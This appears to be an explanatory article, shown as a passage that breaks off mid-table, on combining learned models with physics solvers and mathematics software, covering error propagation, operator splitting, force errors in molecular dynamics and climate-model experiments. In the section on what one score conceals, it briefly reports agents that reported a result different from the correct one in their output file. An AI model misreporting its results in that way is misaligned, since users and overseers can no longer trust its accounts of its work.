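# Combining AI Models with Physics Solvers, Simulators and Mathematics Software: Failure Modes, Validation and Assurance

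## How learned models are joined to scientific software

A hybrid pipeline is a computing system in which at least one learned model and at least one conventional scientific program pass results to each other. The learned model, often a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data. The conventional program follows equations or rules written by people, and may compute fluid flow, simulate the motion of atoms, manipulate formulas or check proofs. People combine the two largely to reduce the amount of computing needed. The National Academies' *Foundation Models and Traditional Modeling* (2025), written for the US Department of Energy, describes conventional programs that have conservation of mass, momentum and energy built in but need a great deal of computing for large regions or long periods. Learned models need little computing once trained, but they lack the same guarantees.

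### A pollutant in a stream

Suppose a tank leaks a dissolved chemical into a stream, and a town downstream needs to know how much will arrive. The current carries the chemical along, mixing spreads it out, and it gradually breaks down. Hydrologists put these processes into one equation, the advection, diffusion and reaction equation. Without a term for new pollutant forming along the way, the version in van Genuchten, Leij and colleagues (2013), in *Exact analytical solutions for contaminant transport in rivers*, reads:

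∂C/∂t = D ∂²C/∂x² − u ∂C/∂x − μC

C is the concentration (mass of chemical per volume of water) at distance x downstream and time t. The left side is the rate at which C changes at a fixed spot.

The term with u is advection: water moving at speed u carries the chemical downstream, so the concentration at a spot rises when the water just upstream is more polluted. The term with D is diffusion. Its second derivative compares the concentration at a spot with that on both sides, so local peaks fall and local dips rise. Diffusion spreads the chemical in both directions, whereas advection carries it in only one (Dartmouth, *Diffusion Advection* lecture notes). In a river, D covers much more than molecular motion, because differences in water speed also spread the chemical. The last term is reaction, here first-order decay, in which the chemical loses a fixed fraction μ of what remains per unit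 of time, as a radioactive substance does.

Van Genuchten and colleagues work through a spill of 1 kilogram into a channel with a cross-section of 10 square metres, a current of 1 metre per second and a D of 5 square metres per second. For a long, uniform channel of area A and a spilled mass m, the equation has an exact solution:

C(x,t) = m / (A√(4πDt)) × exp(−(x − ut)²/(4Dt) − μt)

After 1,000 seconds, the centre of the cloud is 1,000 metres downstream, and nearly all of the chemical lies within 200 metres of it. The peak concentration is 0.40 milligrams per litre without decay and 0.36 with a decay rate of 0.0001 per second.

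Real streams change width and take in water from the sides, and no such formula fits them. A solver computes an approximate solution instead. One example is inside OTIS, a program from the US Geological Survey whose USGS manual Robert Runkel wrote in 1998. OTIS cuts the stream into segments and replaces the derivatives with differences between neighbouring segments. For equal segments of length Δx in a uniform channel, the rate of change in segment i becomes:

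Gᵢ = D(Cᵢ₊₁ − 2Cᵢ + Cᵢ₋₁)/Δx² − u(Cᵢ₊₁ − Cᵢ₋₁)/(2Δx) − μCᵢ

The solver then moves forward in small time steps using the Crank–Nicolson method, which sets the change over each step equal to the step length times the average of G at the start and end of the step. The end values are unknown, so each step requires solving a set of simultaneous equations, one per segment. Halving both the segment length and the time step cuts the error to about a quarter.

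OTIS as a whole is a simulator. It combines the solver with ways to represent the features of a particular stream, such as stretches with different properties, side inflows and stagnant pockets that hold the chemical back. The user describes the case in a few text files, together called the input deck. One line gives the time step in hours, and another gives the decay rate per second.

Mathematics software includes computer algebra systems and proof checkers. A computer algebra system, such as Maple or Mathematica, manipulates formulas exactly. It can differentiate the solution above and confirm that it satisfies the equation. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. For the stream, it could check a proof that the total mass of pollutant never grows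 if none flows in and μ is not negative.

### Five arrangements

Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues (2024), in *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance*, classify systems that combine AI with simulation by whether the AI sits inside the simulation, steers it from outside, or runs alongside it and analyses its output. Which component determines the final answer matters more when deciding whether to trust that answer.

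**A surrogate replaces the solver.** A modeller runs OTIS a few thousand times with different spills, currents and decay rates, then trains a network to reproduce the resulting concentrations. The network then predicts concentrations in place of OTIS. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) connects surrogates with "outer-loop" work, such as design or risk estimation, which requires evaluating the same model many times. OTIS is not run again to check the predictions, and unless the designers add a constraint, the mass in the predicted cloud can add up to 1.3 kilograms after a 1-kilogram spill.

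**A learned closure runs inside the solver.** A closure is needed "whenever a reduced or averaged description is sought", according to *An End-to-End PyTorch Interface for Differentiable PDE Solvers* (2026). OTIS keeps one concentration for the whole width and depth of the main channel, so it needs a closure to represent the effect of the eddies it does not follow. In the equation above, that closure is the single number D. A learned closure could replace D. It would be a network that takes the concentrations in neighbouring segments and the depth and speed of the water, and returns the amount of chemical that mixing moves between the segments. The solver uses that amount to compute the concentrations at the next time step, which then go back into the network.

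Here the solver calculates the mass balance, and the network determines the mixing. If the network predicts the flow from one segment to the next, whatever leaves one segment enters its neighbour, so the total mass stays correct even when the predicted flow is wrong. A network that adjusts each concentration directly does not guarantee this. The network can also replace part of the numerical method, such as the difference formulas. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) lists loss of stability and of conservation outside the training conditions among the risks of doing so.

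**A learned model supplies a first guess, which the solver refines.** Two- and three-dimensional problems often need an iterative method, which starts from a guess, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations (the residual), corrects it, and repeats until the residual falls below a set tolerance. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (2026) lists the usual starting guesses as zeros, random values or the solution from the previous time step. A learned model can supply a guess closer to the solution. OTIS does not need one because its one-dimensional equations are simple enough to solve directly in one pass.

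The solver accepts an answer only when it meets the stopping rule, which tests the residual. For linear equations, a poor starting guess mostly adds computing time. If the reaction is nonlinear, for example because bacteria can only consume so much of the chemical at once, solvers often use Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a series of linear approximations. A poor guess can then make the method fail or lead it to a different solution where several exist. *Learning features from Newton's algorithm* (2026) uses a surrogate to supply the starting guess for Newton's method, drawing on earlier converged solutions. The solver can reject a wrong answer only while the residual test stays in place. If a network also computes the corrections, the iteration may settle on a point that does not solve the equations.

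**An agent writes the input deck and reads the output.** An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and acts on what they return. Given a description of the spill in ordinary English, it writes the OTIS files, starts the run and turns the columns of output into a reply. Decks for engineering simulators can be far more elaborate. The input format of GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock mechanics, has roughly 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, according to *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026). In that paper's system, the language model interprets the request and writes the pieces of the deck that no fixed rule covers, ordinary code converts units, calculates starting pressures and runs checks, and GEOS solves the equations. The software around the language model, including its tools, checks and retry rules, is called the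 harness.

The simulator alone determines the numerical results for the input deck it receives. The agent determines which problem the deck describes and what the user is told about the result, except where a check in the harness intervenes. The National Academies chapter describes agents with more latitude, which choose between a conventional solver and a pretrained network for each task.

**A checker accepts or rejects what a model proposes.** A language model might propose the exact solution given earlier, and a computer algebra system would substitute it into the equation and confirm that the two sides are equal. The check does not depend on how the model arrived at the formula. It tests only the conditions it is given, so the choice of conditions matters. Because the equation is linear, the formula still satisfies it if every concentration is doubled. The checker rejects the doubled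 version only if the conditions also require the cloud's total mass to be 1 kilogram.

### Two senses of "monolithic"

Writers use "monolithic" both for how a system is built and for how people evaluate it. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) use it in the first sense, for a single learned model that combines perception, reasoning and decision. They say a small change to such a model can force its owners to test everything again, and they prefer components with explicit, inspectable boundaries. In the stream example, a monolithic model is a single network that takes a description of the spill and returns the concentration at the town, with no decay rate or solver inside to examine.

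A pipeline is monolithic in the evaluation sense when testers score it as if it were one model. For example, they might compare only its final number with the correct answer, even though its agent, input deck, closure and solver can all be inspected. A system can be monolithic in one sense but not the other. For example, testers can evaluate a single network separately on fast streams, slow streams and chemicals that decay quickly.

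### What one score can conceal

Take a pipeline in which an agent writes the deck and a learned closure supplies the mixing. Someone asks for the peak concentration after 1,000 seconds, with decay. The right answer is 0.36 milligrams per litre and the pipeline returns 0.44. An overall score records an error of 22 per cent. Any one of these faults would produce it:

| Where the fault lies | What happened | What would expose it |
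|---|---|---|
| Learned model | The closure supplies too little mixing, as if D were 3.35 instead of 5 | Comparing the closure's output with known mixing rates |
| Solver | A cruder solver than the one in OTIS, which computes each step from old values alone, takes steps of 3.3 seconds and so cancels a third of the spreading | Running again with a shorter time step |
| Data passed between parts | The agent copies the minus sign from the equation and enters the decay rate as −0.0001, which OTIS treats as production | Comparing the request with the file in which OTIS echoes its settings |
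| Problem statement | The request gives the channel's cross-section as 8.2 square metres instead of 10 | Measuring the channel again |

Each of these faults needs a different remedy. Retraining the closure does not correct a reversed sign, and no test of the software can reveal that somebody measured the stream at the wrong bridge. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) lists real cases of data errors, in which agents reversed the sign of a strain or entered pascals in a column meant for kilopascals. A fault can also enter after the run. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of test questions for agents that use the water-chemistry program PHREEQC, includes cases in which the output file held the correct result but the agent reported something else.

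A good score can also mislead. If the sign is still reversed and the closure supplies too much mixing, as if D were 7.46, the growth and the extra spreading cancel at 1,000 seconds and the pipeline returns the correct peak of 0.36. At 2,000 seconds it returns 0.28, but the true peak is 0.23.

### Terms for testing

Verification checks that software solves its stated equations correctly. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish code verification, which tests software on idealised problems with known answers, from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error on realistic problems that have no exact answer. The OTIS manual gives an example of code verification in which a simulation of a decaying pollutant is compared with an exact formula.

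Validation checks whether the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. It requires observations not used to train or tune the model. The same manual plots simulated chloride against measurements from Uvas Creek in California, but the simulation's parameters came from that experiment, so the agreement shows successful calibration rather than independent validation.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a result may be wrong and what contributes to the error. For the stream, the sources of error include the measured speed of the current, the length of the segments and any process the equation leaves out. A learned component adds error from the limits of its training data and from imperfect training.

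An offline test examines a learned component alone, on stored inputs with known answers. An online test examines it while it runs inside the solver, where its earlier outputs shape its later inputs, so that a closure which mixes slightly too little soon receives clouds sharper than any in its training data. (Brewer and colleagues use "online" for something else, AI that runs at the same time as the simulation.)

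A silent error lets the software finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes this case as a model "that builds and runs but answers wrongly". The reversed decay rate is a silent error because OTIS reports no problem and the curve is smooth and has the right shape.

Detecting such an error depends on what the checks compare. Taverniers and colleagues check the deck's format, the admissibility of its values, its agreement with the request, the physical behaviour of the result, and the agreement of the saved output with the request or a reference. The entry −0.0001 passes the format check because it is a number in the right place. It is admissible because some substances form in streams. A mass balance that includes the production specified in the deck also closes.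 A fidelity check, which tests whether the computed problem is the one requested, reveals the error when the deck is compared with the request, because the request was for a chemical that breaks down.

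## What theory shows about how errors combine

A pipeline's error depends on the errors of its components and on how strongly each component responds to errors in its input. For simple arrangements, a few lines of algebra give an upper bound on the combined error.

### Components in a chain

Suppose a learned model estimates the speed of the current from rainfall and river levels, and a solver uses that speed to compute the concentration of pollutant at the town. Let f be a perfect estimator of the speed and f̂ the learned one. Let g be the exact solution of the equation and ĝ the solver's approximation. For an input x, the pipeline's error is ĝ(f̂(x)) − g(f(x)). Adding and subtracting g(f̂(x)) gives:

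error = [ĝ(f̂(x)) − g(f̂(x))] + [g(f̂(x)) − g(f(x))]

The left-hand bracket is the solver's own error at the speed it received. The right-hand bracket is the change that a wrong speed makes to the exact answer. If each unit of change in the speed changes the exact answer by at most L, then:

|error| ≤ ε_g + L ε_f

Here ε_g is the solver's largest error, ε_f is the learned model's largest error, and L is the sensitivity.

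Sensitivity to an input error can vary a great deal within one problem. In the earlier example of the 1-kilogram spill, suppose the learned model puts the current at 1.01 metres per second instead of 1. After 1,000 seconds, the computed concentration is only 0.5 per cent too low at the true centre of the cloud, but it is 10 per cent too high a hundred metres further downstream, where the concentration falls steeply. If the solver adds its own error of 2 per cent, the downstream result is about 12 per cent too high when that error is upward and about 8 per cent too high when it is downward.

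When a surrogate replaces the solver, an offline test measures the surrogate's error at correct speeds, but the formula needs its error at the speeds the pipeline supplies. If we add and subtract ĝ(f(x)) instead, we can use the offline error, but L becomes the sensitivity of the surrogate rather than the solver. A surrogate can be accurate at all the stored inputs and still change steeply between them, so a good offline score does not limit L.

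### Components in a loop

The simplest model of the feedback between a learned closure and its solver is:

e(n+1) = λe(n) + δ

The error after n steps is e(n). Each step adds a new error δ and multiplies the existing error by λ. Starting from zero, the error is δ after one step, δ(1 + λ) after two and δ(1 + λ + λ²) after three. Summing the series for λ ≠ 1 gives:

e(n) = δ(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

With δ = 0.001, the results are:

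| λ | Error after 100 steps | Error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.170 | 2,096 |

The component is equally accurate in all three rows, so an offline test, which measures δ, gives them the same score. Even in an online test of 100 steps, the errors differ by less than a factor of three.

In practice an error rarely reaches 2,096. The formula assumes that λ stays constant, but a real run either crashes first or reaches a limit set by the physics. A λ above 1 also doesn't always indicate a fault. In turbulent flow and weather, the exact equations amplify small differences, so even a very good closure cannot predict the positions of individual eddies for long. Modellers compare averages over time or space instead.

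The new error δ may also grow as the run drifts away from the training data. Suppose λ is 0.99, but the closure's error at each step is 0.001 + 0.02e(n). Then e(n+1) = 1.01e(n) + 0.001, and a stable run becomes unstable. This happens because of how quickly the closure gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, which a test on familiar inputs cannot measure. This is one reason climate modellers also test learned closures in coupled runs, where the closure and the rest of the model act on each other.

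Numerical analysts studied how errors combine long before neural networks. *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* (Jebeile and Ardourel, 2019) distinguishes the error of a single step from the largest error over many steps. A method is consistent if the one-step error goes to zero as the spatial segments and time steps shrink, and stable if the computed values stay bounded. By the Lax theorem, a consistent linear finite-difference method converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable.

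The stream gives an example of instability. Suppose a solver divides the channel into 10-metre segments, ignores decay, and computes each step from the previous step's values alone. An error that alternates in sign from one segment to the next is multiplied at every step by 1 − 4DΔt/Δx². With time steps of 3.3 seconds, the factor is 0.34 and the error dies out. With steps of 11 seconds, it is −1.2 and the error grows 38-fold in 20 steps, changing sign each time. An engineer can calculate this factor in advance because the method is linear. A neural network is generally not linear, so the Lax theorem does not cover a solver that contains one.

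### Exact parts, wrong whole

Many solvers treat advection, diffusion and reaction one after another within each time step, so that each can have a suitable method. This technique, called operator splitting, also lets a developer replace the method for one process with a neural network without changing the others. The splitting introduces an error even if each process is solved exactly.

Consider a still pool that starts clean. A leak adds 1 milligram per litre per hour, and decay removes the chemical at a rate of 1 per hour. After one hour the concentration is 1 − 1/e, or 0.632 milligrams per litre. A split calculation handles the leak and the decay separately, each with its exact formula:

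| Order within each step | One step of an hour | Ten steps of 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, then decay | 0.368 | 0.601 |
| Decay, then leak | 1.000 | 0.664 |
| Half the leak, decay, the other half of the leak | 0.684 | 0.633 |
| Exact answer | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Suppose a simulation computes a chemical's leak and its decay one after the other in one-hour steps, starting with no chemical present. If it computes the leak first, all the chemical that leaks in during the first hour decays for the full hour, but if it computes the decay first, none of that chemical decays in that step. Running the processes in a fixed order is called Lie–Trotter splitting, and the symmetrical version with half-steps is called Strang splitting. *GenCP* (2026), on learned models of coupled physics, derives an error for Lie–Trotter splitting that shrinks in proportion to the time step. *LegONet* (2026) gives an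 error bound for Strang splitting that is proportional to the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter.

The commutator measures how much the order matters. Let A and B be linear operators that give the rates of change due to two processes. Running B and then A for a time Δt differs from running them together by:

½Δt²(AB − BA)C + smaller terms

The commutator is AB − BA. If it is zero, the order makes no difference and splitting is exact. For advection at a constant speed u and decay at a rate μ that varies along the stream, applying the commutator to the concentration C gives u(dμ/dx)C. Decaying the chemical before moving it applies the rate at its old position, and moving it first applies the rate at its new one.

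In a long, uniform stream, the current speed, mixing and decay rate are the same everywhere, so all three processes commute. A split solver with exact parts would therefore match the exact formula for the spill, however long the time step. The same solver would give wrong results in a stream where the decay is faster in a sunlit stretch. A code verification problem can reveal splitting error only if it includes such a change in conditions.

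Learned parts add their own errors. In the *GenCP* analysis, these are errors in the learned rates of change, and shortening the time step does not remove them. If a network is instead trained to advance the state by one whole step, taking more steps can increase the total error. For example, if each call adds an error of 0.001 regardless of the step length, the total error can reach 0.01 after ten calls and 1 after a thousand.

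*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) measured how the errors of two networks combine. It trained one network for heat diffusion and another for dispersion (in which waves of different lengths travel at different speeds), saved them at several stages of training, and joined them by Strang splitting. The less accurate network largely determined the combined error, over one step and over 250, so improving the better network brought little benefit, but the combined error fell steadily as training continued. The test covered only two processes in one dimension.

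Some designs avoid splitting error. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) adds up the rates of change from all the processes and takes one time step with the total, leaving only the errors in the rates and the error of the time-stepping method. When the parts run in sequence, it helps to know which kind of error dominates. *HyCOP* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that separates the error of the combination from the errors of its modules.

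### Errors that cancel

The bound ε_g + Lε_f covers the worst case, in which the errors point the same way. They can also offset each other, and then a repair can do harm. The previous section described a pipeline with a reversed decay sign and a closure that mixed too much, which together gave the correct peak after 1,000 seconds. Repairing the faults one at a time gives:

| Closure | Sign of the decay rate | Peak (mg per litre) | Error |
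|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes too much | Reversed | 0.36 | None |
| Corrected | Reversed | 0.44 | +22 per cent |
| Mixes too much | Corrected | 0.30 | −18 per cent |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0.36 | None |

A team that scored only the final peak would reject either repair on its own.

Removing one error can increase the total error even when the two only partly cancel. Suppose two errors add, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 and a correlation of −0.5. The standard deviation of their sum is √(9 + 4 − 6), or about 2.6. Eliminating the smaller error raises it to 3. Removing an error with standard deviation σ_b makes the total worse if its correlation with the remaining error, of standard deviation σ_a, is below −σ_b/(2σ_a), which is −1/3 in this example. Tuning tends to produce such correlations, because a modeller who adjusts one part until the whole matches observations may be compensating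 for a fault in another.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied this problem in systems of several learned models. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it lowers one model's test error but raises the test error of a later model in the chain, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new inputs. Retraining rules out the explanation that the later model did worse only because it was fitted to the old inputs.

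Their analysis divides the later model's error into parts. One comes from information the earlier model lost or distorted, which no later model could recover. Another arises when the later model is too simple to use the improved input, for example because it can draw only straight boundaries between classes. The rest comes from limited training data and imperfect training. With two earlier models there is also a compatibility error, because the best version of one depends on the mistakes of the other. In a constructed example, two classifiers make mistakes that offset each other, and a third model uses the pattern to classify every point correctly. Replacing one of the two with a perfect classifier removes the pattern, and the third model does worse.

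The paper's experiment used a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One network estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the two images, and fixed code uses it to calculate distance. Other networks then find the objects. Wu and colleagues trained the disparity network in two ways, and the second version reduced average test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the main car detector's average precision (a score out of 100) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 after retraining, and a different detector design lost about as much. The second disparity network was more accurate at close range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were.

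Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved, but one detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training set included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the detector scored 34.20 with the new disparity network and 30.53 with the old one.

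The measured failures came from a mismatch between what the disparity network's score measured and what the detectors required. Cancelling errors appeared only in the constructed example. The drop for cars was only about one point, on a single dataset. Information in this system flows in one direction, so the analysis does not cover a closure that feeds back into a solver.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises its own instructions and tools after deployment. In one configuration, it accepted seven changes in a single batch, each safe on its own. Together, the changes reversed the balance between the detector's two kinds of mistake, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not restore the original balance.

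### The direction of a force error

In molecular dynamics, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less of simulated time, and repeats. Quantum calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists often use a learned interatomic potential and judge it by its force error. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) derives how such an error affects the energy.

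Let atom i have mass mᵢ, velocity vᵢ and acceleration aᵢ. The total energy according to the quantum reference is the kinetic energy plus the reference potential energy:

H_ref = Σ ½mᵢ|vᵢ|² + U_ref

The kinetic part changes at the rate Σ mᵢvᵢ·aᵢ. The potential part changes at the rate −Σ vᵢ·Fᵢ(ref), because a force is minus the slope of the potential energy. The atoms actually move under the learned forces, so mᵢaᵢ = Fᵢ(learned). Substituting gives:

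dH_ref/dt = Σ vᵢ·(Fᵢ(learned) − Fᵢ(ref))

The bracket is the force error, and its dot product with the velocity gives the part along the atom's motion. For an atom moving at 0.01 ångströms per femtosecond, a force error of 0.05 electronvolts per ångström along its path adds 0.5 millielectronvolts (meV) of energy per femtosecond. An error twice as large, at 80 degrees to the path, adds only 0.17 meV per femtosecond, and one at a right angle adds nothing. The usual check on a simulation is whether its total energy stays constant, but that total is calculated with the learned potential and can stay constant while the reference energy changes.

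Kang and colleagues tested the formula on 474 atoms at the boundary between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte. They started from a saved structure and added a constant correction that made the learned forces exactly right at that point, so the error grew from zero as the atoms moved. They then ran the simulation in two directions with the same total kinetic energy. After 0.25 femtoseconds the results were:

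| | Largest force error on any atom (eV per ångström) | Change in reference energy (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.0600 | 2.562 |
| Direction B | 0.0670 | 1.636 |

Direction B had an 11.6 per cent larger maximum force error, but its force error added 36.1 per cent less energy (work). A second structure showed the same reversal, with a 19.4 per cent larger error and 12.7 per cent less work. The ranking held at all six times tested, from 0.125 to 1 femtosecond.

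Let H_Δ be the matrix of differences in curvature between the reference and learned energies, and v₀ the starting velocities of all the atoms. For a short time t, the force error is roughly H_Δv₀t and the work it does is roughly ½t²v₀ᵀH_Δv₀. The maximum force error depends only on the worst atom, but the work sums positive and negative contributions from all the atoms. In one run, the carbon atom with the largest force error supplied only 1.2 per cent of the total work and ranked seventeenth. In another, the oxygen atom with the largest error removed energy while the total rose.

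Kang and colleagues fixed their predictions before running the reference calculations. Across 24 test points up to 1 femtosecond, the measured work differed from the predictions by less than 4.6 per cent. By 4 femtoseconds, it was 18 to 71 per cent higher than predicted because the atoms had turned away from their starting directions. The experiment shows that ranking two runs by force error alone can give the wrong order. It does not establish which potential would give a better diffusion rate, because simulations of diffusion or chemical reactions run for far longer than 4 femtoseconds.

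In a simpler test in the same paper, the work done by force errors built up. The reference was a mass on a spring of stiffness 1.18, and the surrogate used a stiffness of 1 plus a constant force. The program called the reference for the true force whenever the surrogate's error might otherwise exceed a set tolerance, and then adjusted the constant. The error stayed within the tolerance in all 29,647 intervals without a reference call. Even so, the reference energy rose by an average of 52 per cent over 16 runs of about three oscillations each. After an exact correction, moving a distance d in either direction adds ½(1.18 − 1)d² of energy, so moving back does not remove the energy added by moving forward. This effect accounted for 36.5 of the 52 percentage points, and force errors remaining after the corrections accounted for the rest.

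### Bounding the error of a learned guess

When a learned model supplies a guess to a solver, the solver can sometimes bound the error of that guess without knowing the answer. Suppose the equations are linear, with the form Ax = b. For the stream, x holds the unknown concentrations, A holds the coefficients that link neighbouring segments, and b holds known quantities. For a guess x̂, the residual is r = b − Ax̂. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̂), so the error x − x̂ is A⁻¹r.

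Write ‖x‖ for the size of a vector and ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A can stretch one. Two inequalities follow:

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖ and ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖

Combining them gives:

‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖

The relative error is at most the condition number κ times the relative residual. With κ = 10⁶ and a relative residual of 10⁻⁸, the relative error is at most 10⁻², or 1 per cent. The bound holds however the learned model produced its guess.

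The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. Take the pair of equations x₁ = 1 and 10⁻⁶x₂ = 0, for which κ is 10⁶. The guesses (1, 0.01) and (1.00000001, 0) both leave a residual of 10⁻⁸, but the first is wrong by 1 per cent and the second by one part in 100 million. A small residual is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the modeller also knows the condition number, which can take considerable computing to estimate for a large problem. Many neural networks use single-precision numbers, which carry about seven digits, so a program generally needs higher precision to measure a relative residual of 10⁻⁸ reliably.

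For nonlinear equations, a similar bound holds only close to a solution, with a matrix of derivatives in place of A. If the equations have several solutions, the bound does not show whether the nearby one is physically right.

The bound also takes A and b as given, so it misses mistakes in setting them up. If the decay term has the wrong sign, for example, the solver can still reduce the residual to almost nothing. The bound also leaves out the error from dividing the stream into segments, because A already contains that approximation. Measurement errors can be worse. If they put b off by one part in 10,000, the same algebra allows an error of up to 10⁶ × 10⁻⁴, or 100 times the size of the answer, which is too large a bound to be useful. This is the chain formula again, with the measurements as the earlier component and κ as the sensitivity.

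### Tracing a failure to one component

All these calculations treat the components as separate, each with its own errors. In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the components of large simulations, particularly climate models, can't be separated this way. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) explains their argument and then disputes it.

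The modules of a climate model, such as those for the atmosphere, the ocean and clouds, exchange results throughout a run, so the model's behaviour is, in Lenhard and Winsberg's words, "the complex result of the interaction of the modules". Modellers also build each new module to work with those already in place. They often add kludges, makeshift pieces of code that improve the whole model as it stands. Later modules come to depend on these kludges, which are then hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that nobody can assess one module's merits independently of the others. As evidence, they cited projects that compared many climate models under the same conditions. These projects had set out to trace errors to particular modules, but had largely postponed or dropped that aim. Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) extended the argument to simulation in general and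 gave tuning as one reason that modularity erodes.

In the four-row table of repairs, correcting the closure in the faulty pipeline makes the result worse, but the same correction makes it better once the sign is right. The closure therefore has no fixed share of the error. The final score alone cannot separate the two faults either, because it is one number that depends on two unknowns. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a related result, that diagnosing a system that retrieves documents in several stages requires at least as many independent measures as stages.

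O'Loughlin replies that Lenhard and Winsberg accept that scientists traced some errors, so tracing cannot be impossible, though it may still be extremely difficult. He also objects that their argument is about the inside of a single model, while their evidence comes from comparisons of dozens of models that differed in many ways at once. The first large comparison project involved 31 groups, each with its own tuning methods that outsiders knew little about. Tracing errors in such a comparison would be hard even if every group fully understood its own model.

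The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from successful diagnoses. In one case O'Loughlin describes, researchers compared 15 atmosphere models and found that some implied the ocean carried heat northward across much of the southern hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones, and this corrected the direction. In another, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a model nearly 300 times to find out why it had become too warm with new emissions data, and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of CESM2, an American climate model that became unstable when simulating the last ice age. Restoring an earlier version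 of its cloud physics fixed the instability and led to the discovery of incorrect particle concentrations.

A sceptic can answer that the clouds were at fault only in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin objects that this answer would dismiss any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against it. The disagreement narrows if one separates assigning blame from finding a fix. When errors interact, as in the table, there may be no definite percentage of the blame to assign to each module. The climate scientists still found a change that fixed the failure for a good physical reason. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that modules interact in ways that do not simply add up, and describe understanding of components as a matter of degree.

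Testing every combination of old and corrected versions takes 4 runs for two components, 16 for four and more than a million for twenty. Each test also needs a replacement that people have reason to trust, such as the cloud observations. A four-part pipeline of an agent, an input deck, a closure and a solver is small enough to test this way if its builders can swap each part separately. In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (2026), O'Loughlin recommends the same approach for learned climate models, testing whether a fault persists after changing one module or physical constraint.

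Winsberg makes a related claim, that modellers cannot separate verification from validation. Jebeile and Ardourel accept this for many complex simulations, but argue that in fields such as aerospace and defence, engineers can use formal mathematical methods to verify the code without relying on agreement with measurements.

A learned closure that trains while running inside a solver can learn to offset the solver's numerical errors as well as represent the missing physics. Shortening the time step would then make the solver more accurate but might make the pipeline less accurate. A contract stating the closure's guarantees and assumptions would therefore have to specify the solver and the time step.

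## Experiments with learned components running inside solvers

In theory, a closure with a small error at each step can still ruin a long run. Climate modellers and chemists have tested how well offline accuracy can be used to predict this by running learned components with known offline scores inside simulations for up to a million steps.

### The loop in a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns and each column into levels. Clouds are much smaller than a column, so the model needs a closure for them. One costly solution puts a small cloud simulator inside every column. In the version that Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, worked with, 384 columns of 60 levels cover the globe, and each contains a two-dimensional cloud simulator with a grid spacing of 2 kilometres. A network trained on the inputs and outputs of these cloud simulators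 can replace them. Each 20-minute step then has four parts:

1. The host climate model moves air, heat and moisture between columns.
2. The network receives the temperature, humidity, cloud and wind at every level of a column, together with surface conditions such as sunlight and sea ice.
3. The network returns the rates at which small-scale processes heat, moisten and accelerate the air, as well as the rain, snow and radiation reaching the ground.
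4. The host model applies these rates for 20 minutes, and the next step starts from the result.

One simulated year takes 26,280 steps, so an error in the network's output has many chances to feed back into its input.

### Ninety networks in one climate model

In 2024, the data science platform Kaggle hosted a competition to predict the output of these cloud simulators, using a dataset called ClimSim. About 700 teams competed for $50,000. The organisers ranked them by their average offline R², defined for each output as:

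R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the correct value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the correct values. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting ȳ every time scores 0. Hundreds of teams beat the strongest earlier network, which used a design called a U-Net.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the winners' ideas also helped online. They took one network design from each of the top five teams, added the U-Net, and trained all six in five configurations. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which determine random choices in training such as the starting weights, and ran all 90 resulting networks in the climate model.

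Most of the winners' offline lead disappeared once all the designs had the same inputs and training procedure and no longer relied on blends of several networks. The Squeezeformer, from the first-placed team, still had the highest offline scores. The coupled runs went as follows:

| Configuration | What it changes | Failures among the 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | All three runs with the ConvNeXt design drifted badly |
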